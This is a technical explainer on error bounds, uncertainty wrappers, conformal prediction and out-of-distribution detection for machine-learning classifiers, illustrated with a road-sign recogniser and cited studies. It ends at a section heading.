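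If the recogniser makes $k$ mistakes, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer mistakes would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

For 4 mistakes in 400 cases, the observed error rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.3%.

As with any held-out score, the test images must be representative and independent, and independence is hard to achieve with video. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) note in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* that the training images of the German sign benchmark come from only 1,307 series, each with about 30 images of one sign as the car approaches it. If graffiti makes the recogniser misread a sign in one frame, the recogniser will probably misread that sign in the next. A test with 3,000 images of 100 signs may therefore provide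 little more evidence than 100 independent cases, for which the bound is 3%.

The recogniser must also stay unchanged after the test, and developers must not use the test to choose it. Suppose they try 20 models that each have a true error rate of 0.1% and whose mistakes are independent. Each model has a 5% chance of naming all 3,000 images correctly, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. They can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the 20 models, but the chosen model must then name about 6,000 images without a mistake.

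Wrong labels in test data can hide a model's mistakes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recogniser that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. In a test on 100,000 correctly labelled images of stop signs, it would have to miss fewer than 149, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200. If 0.1% of the labels could be wrong and each wrong label could hide a miss, the limit falls to 64.

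### Uncertainty wrappers

A single bound for the whole test gives the same uncertainty for a sign in sunshine and a sign in heavy rain. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a wrapper, a separate program that treats the model as a black box and adds a more specific bound to each output.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how developers build a decision tree to estimate a model's uncertainty. Developers first list quality factors that could affect the error rate, such as rain, darkness, blur or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each, for example with a rain sensor. They then run the model on labelled images and record whether each answer is right. A learning method uses these records to grow the tree, which splits the images by one factor at a time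 so that images in the same group have similar error rates. The final groups are the tree's leaves.

The tree chose its splits to fit those records, so the error rates in its leaves may be too optimistic. Developers therefore sort fresh, representative images into the leaves and calculate an upper bound for each leaf from its new error count. In use, the wrapper measures the quality factors, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound together with the model's answer. A small tree might give these results at 95% confidence:

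| Leaf | Errors in fresh data | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, sign nearby | 0 in 400 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Dry, sign far away | 4 in 400 | 1% | 2.3% |
| Rain | 40 in 400 | 10% | 13% |

A tree with more leaves describes the situation more precisely, but each leaf has fewer images, which loosens its bound. If the second leaf had 40 errors in 4,000 images instead of 4 in 400, its bound would be 1.3%. More leaves also make it more likely that at least one bound is too low. With 20 leaves at 95% confidence, one bound on average could be too low, so developers usually choose a higher confidence level.

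The leaf bounds apply only within the model's intended scope. A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability $u_s$ that the model is currently outside it, for example from the car's GPS position. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that the model is never right there. If $u_q$ is the leaf's bound, the combined uncertainty is

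$$u = u_q(1-u_s) + u_s$$

A leaf bound of 2.3% and a 1% probability of being out of scope give 3.3%.

Applying the same formula changes the miss rate a test must support. In the stop sign example, Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.05% of uses are out of scope, because the car has crossed into France or the authorities have changed the sign. The test must then support a miss rate of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. Warnings during use relax this requirement. If the system flags at least 30% of the misses, 0.21% is enough. If a GPS check also catches about half of the out-of-scope uses, 0.25% is enough. The 0.05% estimate must rest partly on expert judgement.

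### How well wrappers have worked

Groß and colleagues built a wrapper for a network that recognises German road signs. They added rain, haze, dirt and other defects to the benchmark's images, in combinations based on weather records and street locations, and followed each sign through ten frames. The network misread 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over the frames seen so far lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame.

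Their wrapper used features of the whole series, such as the share of frames that agreed with the majority vote, as well as the usual quality factors. In 65.9% of cases, it gave its lowest error bound, 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. Its Brier score was 0.036, compared with 0.066 for a wrapper that judged single frames and 0.050 when that wrapper's estimates were paired with the majority vote.

Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive frames, which would be valid if mistakes were independent. The resulting uncertainty estimates were far too low. Ten frames with an 8% error rate each would give a combined uncertainty of about one in 90 billion, but the vote was wrong 3.69% of the time.

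The 99.9% is too high, because the calibration images were not independent either. They came from 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways. The bounds held on the test images, but these had the same structure. All the images were in scope, so the study did not include or test the wrapper's scope estimate.

A medical study shows how dependence between cases can make the bounds too low. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, wrapped small networks that identify blood cell types, and used the results to calculate a range for the proportion of each type in a blood sample. Most ranges contained the true proportion, but some were too narrow. The calibration data held 2.3 million cells from only 33 blood samples, and cells from one sample tend to share peculiarities. In another sample, the network was right, but the wrapper reported high uncertainty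 because the human labels were inaccurate.

Another weakness of decision trees is that their bounds can change abruptly at a split. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 can get very different bounds. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. The best, a random forest, which averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122). But the part of the score that measures miscalibration was far worse, at 0.113 compared with 0.0007. For a safety bound, this miscalibration seems a bigger problem than the tree's abrupt changes.

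### Split conformal prediction

A wrapper keeps the model's single answer and reports how likely it is to be wrong. Conformal prediction instead fixes the error rate in advance and returns as many answers as needed to meet that rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

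Developers set aside $n$ labelled images that the model has not trained on and choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. For each image, they calculate a score that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct sign. They sort the scores and take the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, they calculate the score that each of the 43 signs would have if it were the correct one, and keep every sign whose score is at most the threshold.

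Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images and the coverage target is 90%. Since $1{,}001 \times 0.9 = 900.9$, which rounds up to 901, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If this score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every sign with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives 55% to a 30 km/h limit and 40% to an 80 km/h limit, the set contains both. When it gives 97% to a stop sign, the set contains only the stop sign.

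The proof of coverage needs only one assumption about the data, called exchangeability: all orderings of the 1,000 calibration images and the new image are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The score of the new image's true sign is then equally likely to hold any position from 1 to 1,001 among all the scores, if there are no ties. The set contains the true sign exactly when that score is no larger than the 901st smallest calibration score, which happens when it holds position 901 or lower. The probability of this is

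$$\frac{901}{1{,}001} \approx 90.01\%$$

In general, coverage is $k/(n+1)$, which lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, but those sets would contain about 39 of the 43 signs, chosen at random. A better model makes the sets smaller.

The same steps produce intervals for numerical predictions. If a deep ensemble predicts the distance to a sign with a mean and a standard deviation, the score can be the absolute error divided by the standard deviation. A threshold of 3.1 then gives an interval that extends 3.1 standard deviations on each side of the mean. This calibration corrects intervals that are too narrow, provided the new data resemble the calibration data.

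For a good sign recogniser, 90% coverage is a weak target, since the best network of 2011 was already right over 99% of the time with a single answer. A higher target needs more data. For 99.9% coverage, if there are fewer than 999 calibration images, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the set has to contain every sign. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) applied the method to leading image models of the time on ImageNet and found that it failed to provide the guarantees that safety-critical applications would need.

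The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. A particular set of 1,000 images can give a threshold that is somewhat too low or too high. If the scores have no ties, the resulting coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 1,000 images, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%, and with 100 images, between about 84% and 95%.

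Developers who need a guarantee for their own calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 images, the 916th smallest score gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. This is the binomial test bound again. The 916th score leaves 84 scores above it, and 84 is the most misses a test with 1,000 cases can have and still support a miss rate below 10%. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee for a single calibrated predictor because the usual guarantee is not very informative about a single predictor when data are scarce.

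### Day, night and the individual photograph

Suppose nine tenths of the images come from daytime driving and one tenth from night driving. If the prediction sets contain the true sign for 95% of the daytime images and 45% of the night images, the overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

The guarantee is satisfied, but a driver at night gets sets that are wrong more often than right.

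Developers can fix this by calibrating each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. If 900 of 1,000 calibration images are from the day and 100 are from the night, the day threshold is the 811th smallest day score and the night threshold is the 91st smallest night score. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, and the sets become smaller by day and larger at night. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) notes that this leaves each group with a smaller calibration set. With only 100 night images, the actual coverage at night could easily be 85% or 95%.

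The system must also be able to tell which group a new image belongs to, and developers can't keep adding groups. Ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 groups, about as many as there are calibration images. With a 90% target, any new image in a group with fewer than nine calibration images gets a prediction set containing all 43 signs.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every individual input:

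$$P\big(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $C(x)$ is the prediction set for input $x$ and $Y$ is the true output. No useful method can guarantee this for all distributions if inputs vary continuously, so that the exact same input practically never occurs twice. For a new photograph, the calibration images can't rule out any of the 43 signs, because none of those images is identical to it. A method with the guarantee would therefore have to include each sign with a probability of at least 90%. Its sets would contain at least 38.7 signs on average, no better than with random scores. For numerical predictions, *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that the intervals would need infinite average length for almost every input.

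The theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital photographs, because they have finitely many possible pixel values, but there are so many possible images that this makes no practical difference. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits the original result to Vovk and colleagues in 2005 and reports that later work found similar difficulties even for some weaker targets.

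Other weaker targets are achievable. Coverage for every input is equivalent to correct average coverage under every possible weighting of the inputs. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) relaxes this by requiring approximately correct coverage only under a chosen family of weightings. One weighting might count only night images and another only rainy ones, and these groups may overlap.

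One can also limit how many inputs have poor coverage without knowing which ones they are. If the average miss rate is 10%, then at most 18% of the inputs can have a miss rate of 55% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 10%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives bounds of this kind and a sharper one that uses the variance $v$ of coverage between inputs. The share of inputs whose coverage is at least $t$ below the average is at most

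$$\frac{v}{v + t^2}$$

In the day and night example, if coverage is the same for all images within each group, $v$ is 0.0225 and night coverage is 0.45 below the average. The bound is then exactly 10%, which is the share of night images. Colombo shows how to estimate a version of this bound from data and suggests the variance as a practical way to measure how evenly a method covers its inputs.

### When the conditions change

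Suppose the share of night images rises from 10% to 40% in winter. With a single threshold, coverage falls to $0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 45\% = 75\%$. The new images come from a different distribution than the calibration images, so exchangeability fails and the proof doesn't apply.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the correct output for each input has not, developers can give the calibration images different weights. (Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift.) An image's weight $w(x)$ is how much more common such inputs are now than in the calibration data. Here a daytime image gets $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ and a night image gets $0.4/0.1 = 4$. The threshold is then the smallest $q$ for which

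$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $s_i$ is the score of calibration image $i$. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this restores 90% average coverage under the new mix. It doesn't guarantee 90% at night, which would still take a separate threshold.

The method requires known weights and calibration data that include every kind of new input (*KMM-CP*, 2026). If the calibration images contain no snow, reweighting them cannot provide information about errors on snowy signs.

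Developers can estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions, but coverage then depends on the accuracy of the estimates. According to *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026), the guaranteed coverage falls by the average relative error of the weights, so weights that are off by 5% on average reduce a 90% guarantee to 85%. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) approximates the largest coverage error over several target levels at once, with finite-sample error bounds, assuming that no weight is extremely large.

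Weighting also makes the result depend more on which calibration images developers happened to draw. In the winter example, the 100 night images carry 40% of the weight, and a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 500 instead of 1,000. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) proves that part of this loss is unavoidable and shows how much to raise the target level so that the guarantee holds with high probability for a given calibration set.

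Even without a precise description of the change, one can bound the loss of coverage. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is $d$ between the old and new conditions, coverage falls by at most $d$. For the change from 10% to 40% night images, $d$ is 0.3, so the guarantee drops to 60%, although actual coverage is 75%. For gradual change, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving more weight to recent calibration scores, with a similar bound that depends on the amount of drift. Such bounds are useful only if one can put an upper limit on $d$, which is difficult before the new conditions arrive.

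In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the model's own labels to calibrate on unlabelled images from the new conditions. Their coverage bounds depend on how well the model classifies and how far the images have shifted. In experiments on digits and small photographs, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

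### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods make no assumption about how the data change. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the system checks after each prediction whether its set contained the true output. It then updates the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to choose the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

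Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next sets larger, while each success makes them slightly smaller. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every output, so a miss is impossible and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and the certain miss brings it down. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

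$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ both 0.1 and a step size of 0.02, the miss rate over 10,000 predictions must be within half a percentage point of 10%, however the data change.

In *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the costs of AI agents, a fixed threshold calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%. The limits were too conservative and would have made the system reject work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to 90.0%.

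Even a system that ignores the images can satisfy the long-run guarantee, by returning all 43 signs nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The guarantee also allows long runs of misses, for example just after nightfall, if there are enough successes at other times. The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows beforehand. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes later methods that control coverage over shorter periods or within groups. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how enforcing this coverage can add to the prediction error.

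The main obstacle to using the method in a car is that it needs the true output. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that the method assumes the system observes this output later, for instance at the next step. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature meets this condition, but a car that misreads a sign in the snow may never find out what the sign showed. A clearer frame from closer up could sometimes serve as a substitute.

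### Wrappers and prediction sets compared

For a blurred speed limit sign, an uncertainty wrapper might return "30 km/h, with an error probability of at most 13%", while conformal prediction might return the set {30, 80} with 90% coverage.

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One sign and an error bound | A set of signs |
| Developers choose | The confidence level | The coverage |
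| Varies between images | The bound | The size of the set |
| Guarantee averages over | Images in the same leaf | All images and all possible calibration sets |
| Outside the scope | Adds a separate estimate, assuming the worst | No guarantee |

When a conformal set with 90% average coverage contains only one sign, the probability that this sign is right can be below 90%. Suppose 80% of images get one-sign sets, which are right 88% of the time, and the rest get larger sets, which contain the true sign 98% of the time. Average coverage is then 90%. A wrapper's error bound applies to the single answer, but it is an average over the images in a leaf of its decision tree. If the tree doesn't distinguish wet snow from rain, the bound may be much too low for a snowy sign.

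*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compares the two methods with each other and with a method that estimates uncertainty inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of the two did best at adapting set size to the difficulty of the input and at keeping coverage even across kinds of input.

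The choice between an error bound and a prediction set also depends on what the system can do with the output. A car can act safely on the set of speed limits {30, 80} by driving at 30. It has no safe option if the set contains "keep left" and "keep right", but with an error bound on the more likely sign, it could at least judge the risk of following that sign.

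## Detecting inputs outside the data or the intended scope

Error bounds and coverage guarantees from held-out data no longer apply when new inputs come from a different source, so a system that relies on them needs a way to detect such inputs. Most detectors compute a score for each input, and the system abstains when the score crosses a threshold. However, it is often unclear what the detector is supposed to detect.

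### Three questions for one detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that engineers often expect one detector to answer: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether it is outside the intended scope, and whether the model's output is likely to be wrong. For road signs, the answer to any one of these can be yes while the other two are no.

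| Photograph | Unlike the training data? | Outside the scope? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German 50 km/h sign in snow, which the model reads correctly | Yes | No | No |
| An American stop sign in clear weather, which the model names correctly | No | Yes | No |
| A distant German 30 km/h sign in ordinary daylight, which the model reads as 80 | No | No | Yes |

A detector that is perfect for one of these questions would misclassify two of the three photographs if engineers used it for another.

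In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong outputs it catches. If it rejects the snowy sign, which the network classifies correctly, the system loses a correct answer. If it accepts the distant sign, which the network misclassifies, the system acts on a wrong answer. They tested six detectors with two networks and 27 shifted data sets. Good scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and those scores did not show which detector was best at catching errors.

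The border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also partly arbitrary. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks where the photographs become unfamiliar, but anyone with the labels can count the wrong outputs at each step.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ can be written in two ways:

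$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, as when the share of night photographs rises in winter. Detection researchers often use the term for any change in appearance that does not change the label, and call the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*.

In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of 30 and 80 km/h signs, and correctly gives a blurred sign a 40% probability of being a 30. In a town where the signs look the same but 30s are nine times as common as 80s, the odds become $0.4 \times 9$ to $0.6 \times 1$. The probability of a 30 rises to 86%, so the best guess changes from 80 to 30.

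In *concept drift*, the correct output for the same input changes. Kläs considers this unavoidable in the long run unless the relationship between input and output depends solely on stable physical laws, because test data always come from the past. His example is the 2017 revision of German traffic signs, though such revisions can also cause other kinds of shift. When the authorities withdraw a sign, the correct output for a photograph of one still standing changes, which is concept drift. A newly introduced sign adds a class, and a redesigned sign with the same meaning changes only the appearance.

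A detector whose only input is the photograph cannot identify when a sign has lost its meaning, because the photograph may be identical to one in the training data.

### Checks on known limits

The most direct way to check whether an input is within the intended scope is to measure the conditions that define that scope. If a recogniser is meant for German roads in daylight at up to 130 km/h, the car can check its GPS position, light sensor and speedometer against those limits. The GPS check would catch the American stop sign, which a detector based on appearance would probably accept.

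This works only for limits that somebody has written down. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operating conditions. Limits on a vehicle's position or the weather also don't translate directly into properties of an image. For a system that detects runways during landing, Dario and colleagues cite work that converted limits on the aircraft's position into limits on the geometry of the image. For boundaries that nobody considered in advance, Kläs suggests detectors for novel inputs.

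### Scores from a classifier

The simplest of these detectors uses the classifier's highest softmax probability and rejects an image if that probability is too low. Another common score is the *energy* score, which uses the raw scores $z_k$ and a temperature $T$:

$$E(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

In this form, a high value suggests that the input resembles the training data. Suppose a model with three classes gives one photograph the scores (10, 5, 5) and another the scores (5, 0, 0). Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the highest probability is 98.7% for both. With $T = 1$, their energy scores are 10.01 and 5.01, so a threshold of 8 would reject only the second photograph.

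Other detectors measure distance in a network's feature space. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average $\mu_c$, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of the image's features and $\Sigma$ describes their variation within classes. If the features are independent, a deviation of 2 in a feature with a standard deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance, while a deviation of 0.5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest training images.

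A detector can also check whether the features a network normally relies on are present in its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when they are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

### Why density models can prefer foreign images

A density model learns $p(x)$, how densely the training data cover each region of the input space. Flagging low-density inputs as unfamiliar can miss inputs that differ from the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of density model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs like those in the training data.

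One cause is that a point can have high density although almost no data lie near it. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 colour values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

In a typical image the squared values add up to about 3,072. In a uniformly grey image, where every value is 0, they add up to 0. The grey image's log density is therefore higher by 1,536, which makes its density about $10^{667}$ times as high. Yet a sample from this distribution would practically never look uniformly grey, because typical images lie far from the peak, where the density is lower but the volume is vastly larger.

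The same effect occurs with real images, though they are less simple. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes how images from outside the training distribution can get higher likelihoods if they have the same mean as the training data but less variation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images got the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. A score that corrected for complexity worked about as well as, or better than, the best detectors of the time.

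Even a perfect density model would lack some of the necessary information. If $q(x)$ is the density of unfamiliar inputs and $\pi$ is their share among all inputs, the odds that $x$ is unfamiliar are

$$\frac{\pi\, q(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

and the training data reveal neither $\pi$ nor $q$. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single number as input. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also treats low numbers as unusual. A badly wrong model centred far below zero treats only high numbers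 as unusual and reaches 92.1%.

### When detection is possible in principle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether a method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the method's expected loss approaches the lowest that any function available to it could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

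Detection is impossible if every pair of distributions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, because the two can overlap. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and one that rejects everything is wrong with probability $1-\alpha$. The better choice depends on whether $\alpha$ is above one half, which a detector cannot learn from training data that contain only familiar inputs.

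Fang and colleagues prove that even when overlap is ruled out, detection is impossible for many limited classes of functions. For fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but that doesn't help in practice. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, and again find that detection can be impossible.

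Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtain more positive results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. The table combines their results with those of Fang and colleagues.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | Not in general |
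| The inputs are bounded and only finitely many familiar distributions are possible | Only if, for each one, a single function is nearly the best both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it |
| A gap of more than a known distance $\tau$ separates them | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly enough | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions |
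| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all distributions |

When a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a simple method is to accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example, since no unfamiliar input can be that close. More examples cover more of the familiar inputs, but covering all of them can take an enormous number. Suppose familiar inputs fill a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length $10\tau$, and distance means the largest difference in any one dimension. Each example then covers a cube with sides of at most $2\tau$, so covering all familiar inputs takes at least $5^{100}$ examples, or about $10^{70}$.

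Practical detectors therefore depend on features that place familiar inputs close together and unfamiliar ones elsewhere. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They also suspect that some unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may be impossible to detect, because the two kinds may overlap.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

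Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that neither a classifier's probabilities nor feature distances give the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The classifier's probabilities indicate how uncertain it is between the known classes, and feature distances indicate whether the input produces unusual features.

They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network produced nearly the same features for both. Probabilities can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar. When a photograph shows several known objects, the classifier rightly splits its probability among them. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors based on the classifier's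 scores could distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%.

Several obvious ways to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs have similar problems. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the last class. It put bottles and cans in that class, but often classified hamsters and mice as keyboards or porcupines. Training another network to be uncertain on a broad collection of other images improved detection in most tests, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. More training data from known classes can also make estimates of epistemic uncertainty less useful for detection, because it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters without making unknown classes less likely to appear.

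Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the error is unavoidable. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to train on. The classifier still couldn't separate the two completely. With the largest network, more than 5% error remained on a difficult data set. That figure isn't a strict lower limit, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. But the more general objection, that the training labels don't determine which features will reveal an unknown class, still holds.

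### Results on near and far inputs

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs *near* if they resemble the training classes and *far* if they differ more obviously. According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the standard benchmark OpenOOD counts images of house numbers as far from CIFAR-10. Density models therefore failed on a supposedly easy case.

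*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on OpenOOD with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the familiar data. The table shows the AUROC of six detectors with two networks, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and the older ResNet-50. ASH simplifies a network's internal activity before computing a score.

| Detector | Transformer, near | Transformer, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
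|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 62.4% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 90.7% | 68.6% | 90.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0% | 92.7% | 55.4% | 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to equal length | 79.9% | 93.3% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| ASH | 53.2% | 51.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

The best results are around 80% for near inputs and above 93% for far ones. Results also depend heavily on the network. ASH has the highest scores in the table with ResNet-50 but is close to chance with the transformer.

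Shin and Kim explain that far images mostly fail to activate the features typical of their predicted class, whereas near images activate them much as real members of the class do. They therefore measure how unusual an image is along the 16 directions of internal activity most typical of each class. Adding this score to the 18 detectors on seven networks improved results on near images in all 126 combinations, though the gain was small for the strongest detectors. With the transformer, the scaled Mahalanobis detector's result rose from 79.9% to 81.1% on near images but fell from 93.3% to 92.3% on far ones.

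Mistakes in ImageNet itself provide an even harder test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled as an electric ray. With each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best of 21 detectors on eight ordinary classifiers still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones.

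With EVA02-L, one of these classifiers, the best detector for each data set accepted 1.2% of photographs of plants, 16.9% of images in NINCO, a carefully checked set of unknown classes, and 65.0% of the new images. A developer couldn't have known beforehand which detector would be best. The new images are also deliberately difficult, because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. But road signs pose a similar problem, since a German sign outside the benchmark's 43 classes may differ from a known one only in its symbol.

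Models that compare images with written labels did somewhat better. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list similar categories outside ImageNet for each class, and rejected images that matched these better than the known classes. The best model still accepted 51% of the images of unfamiliar objects. This fell to 6% when they supplied the objects' correct names, so the model could distinguish most of the images, but only when given the names in advance.

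Mistakes in building a benchmark can distort such results. Some older collections of "unfamiliar" images contain known classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes another mistake, in which researchers treat a class as unfamiliar even though the model has trained on it.

### Using a detector with measured errors

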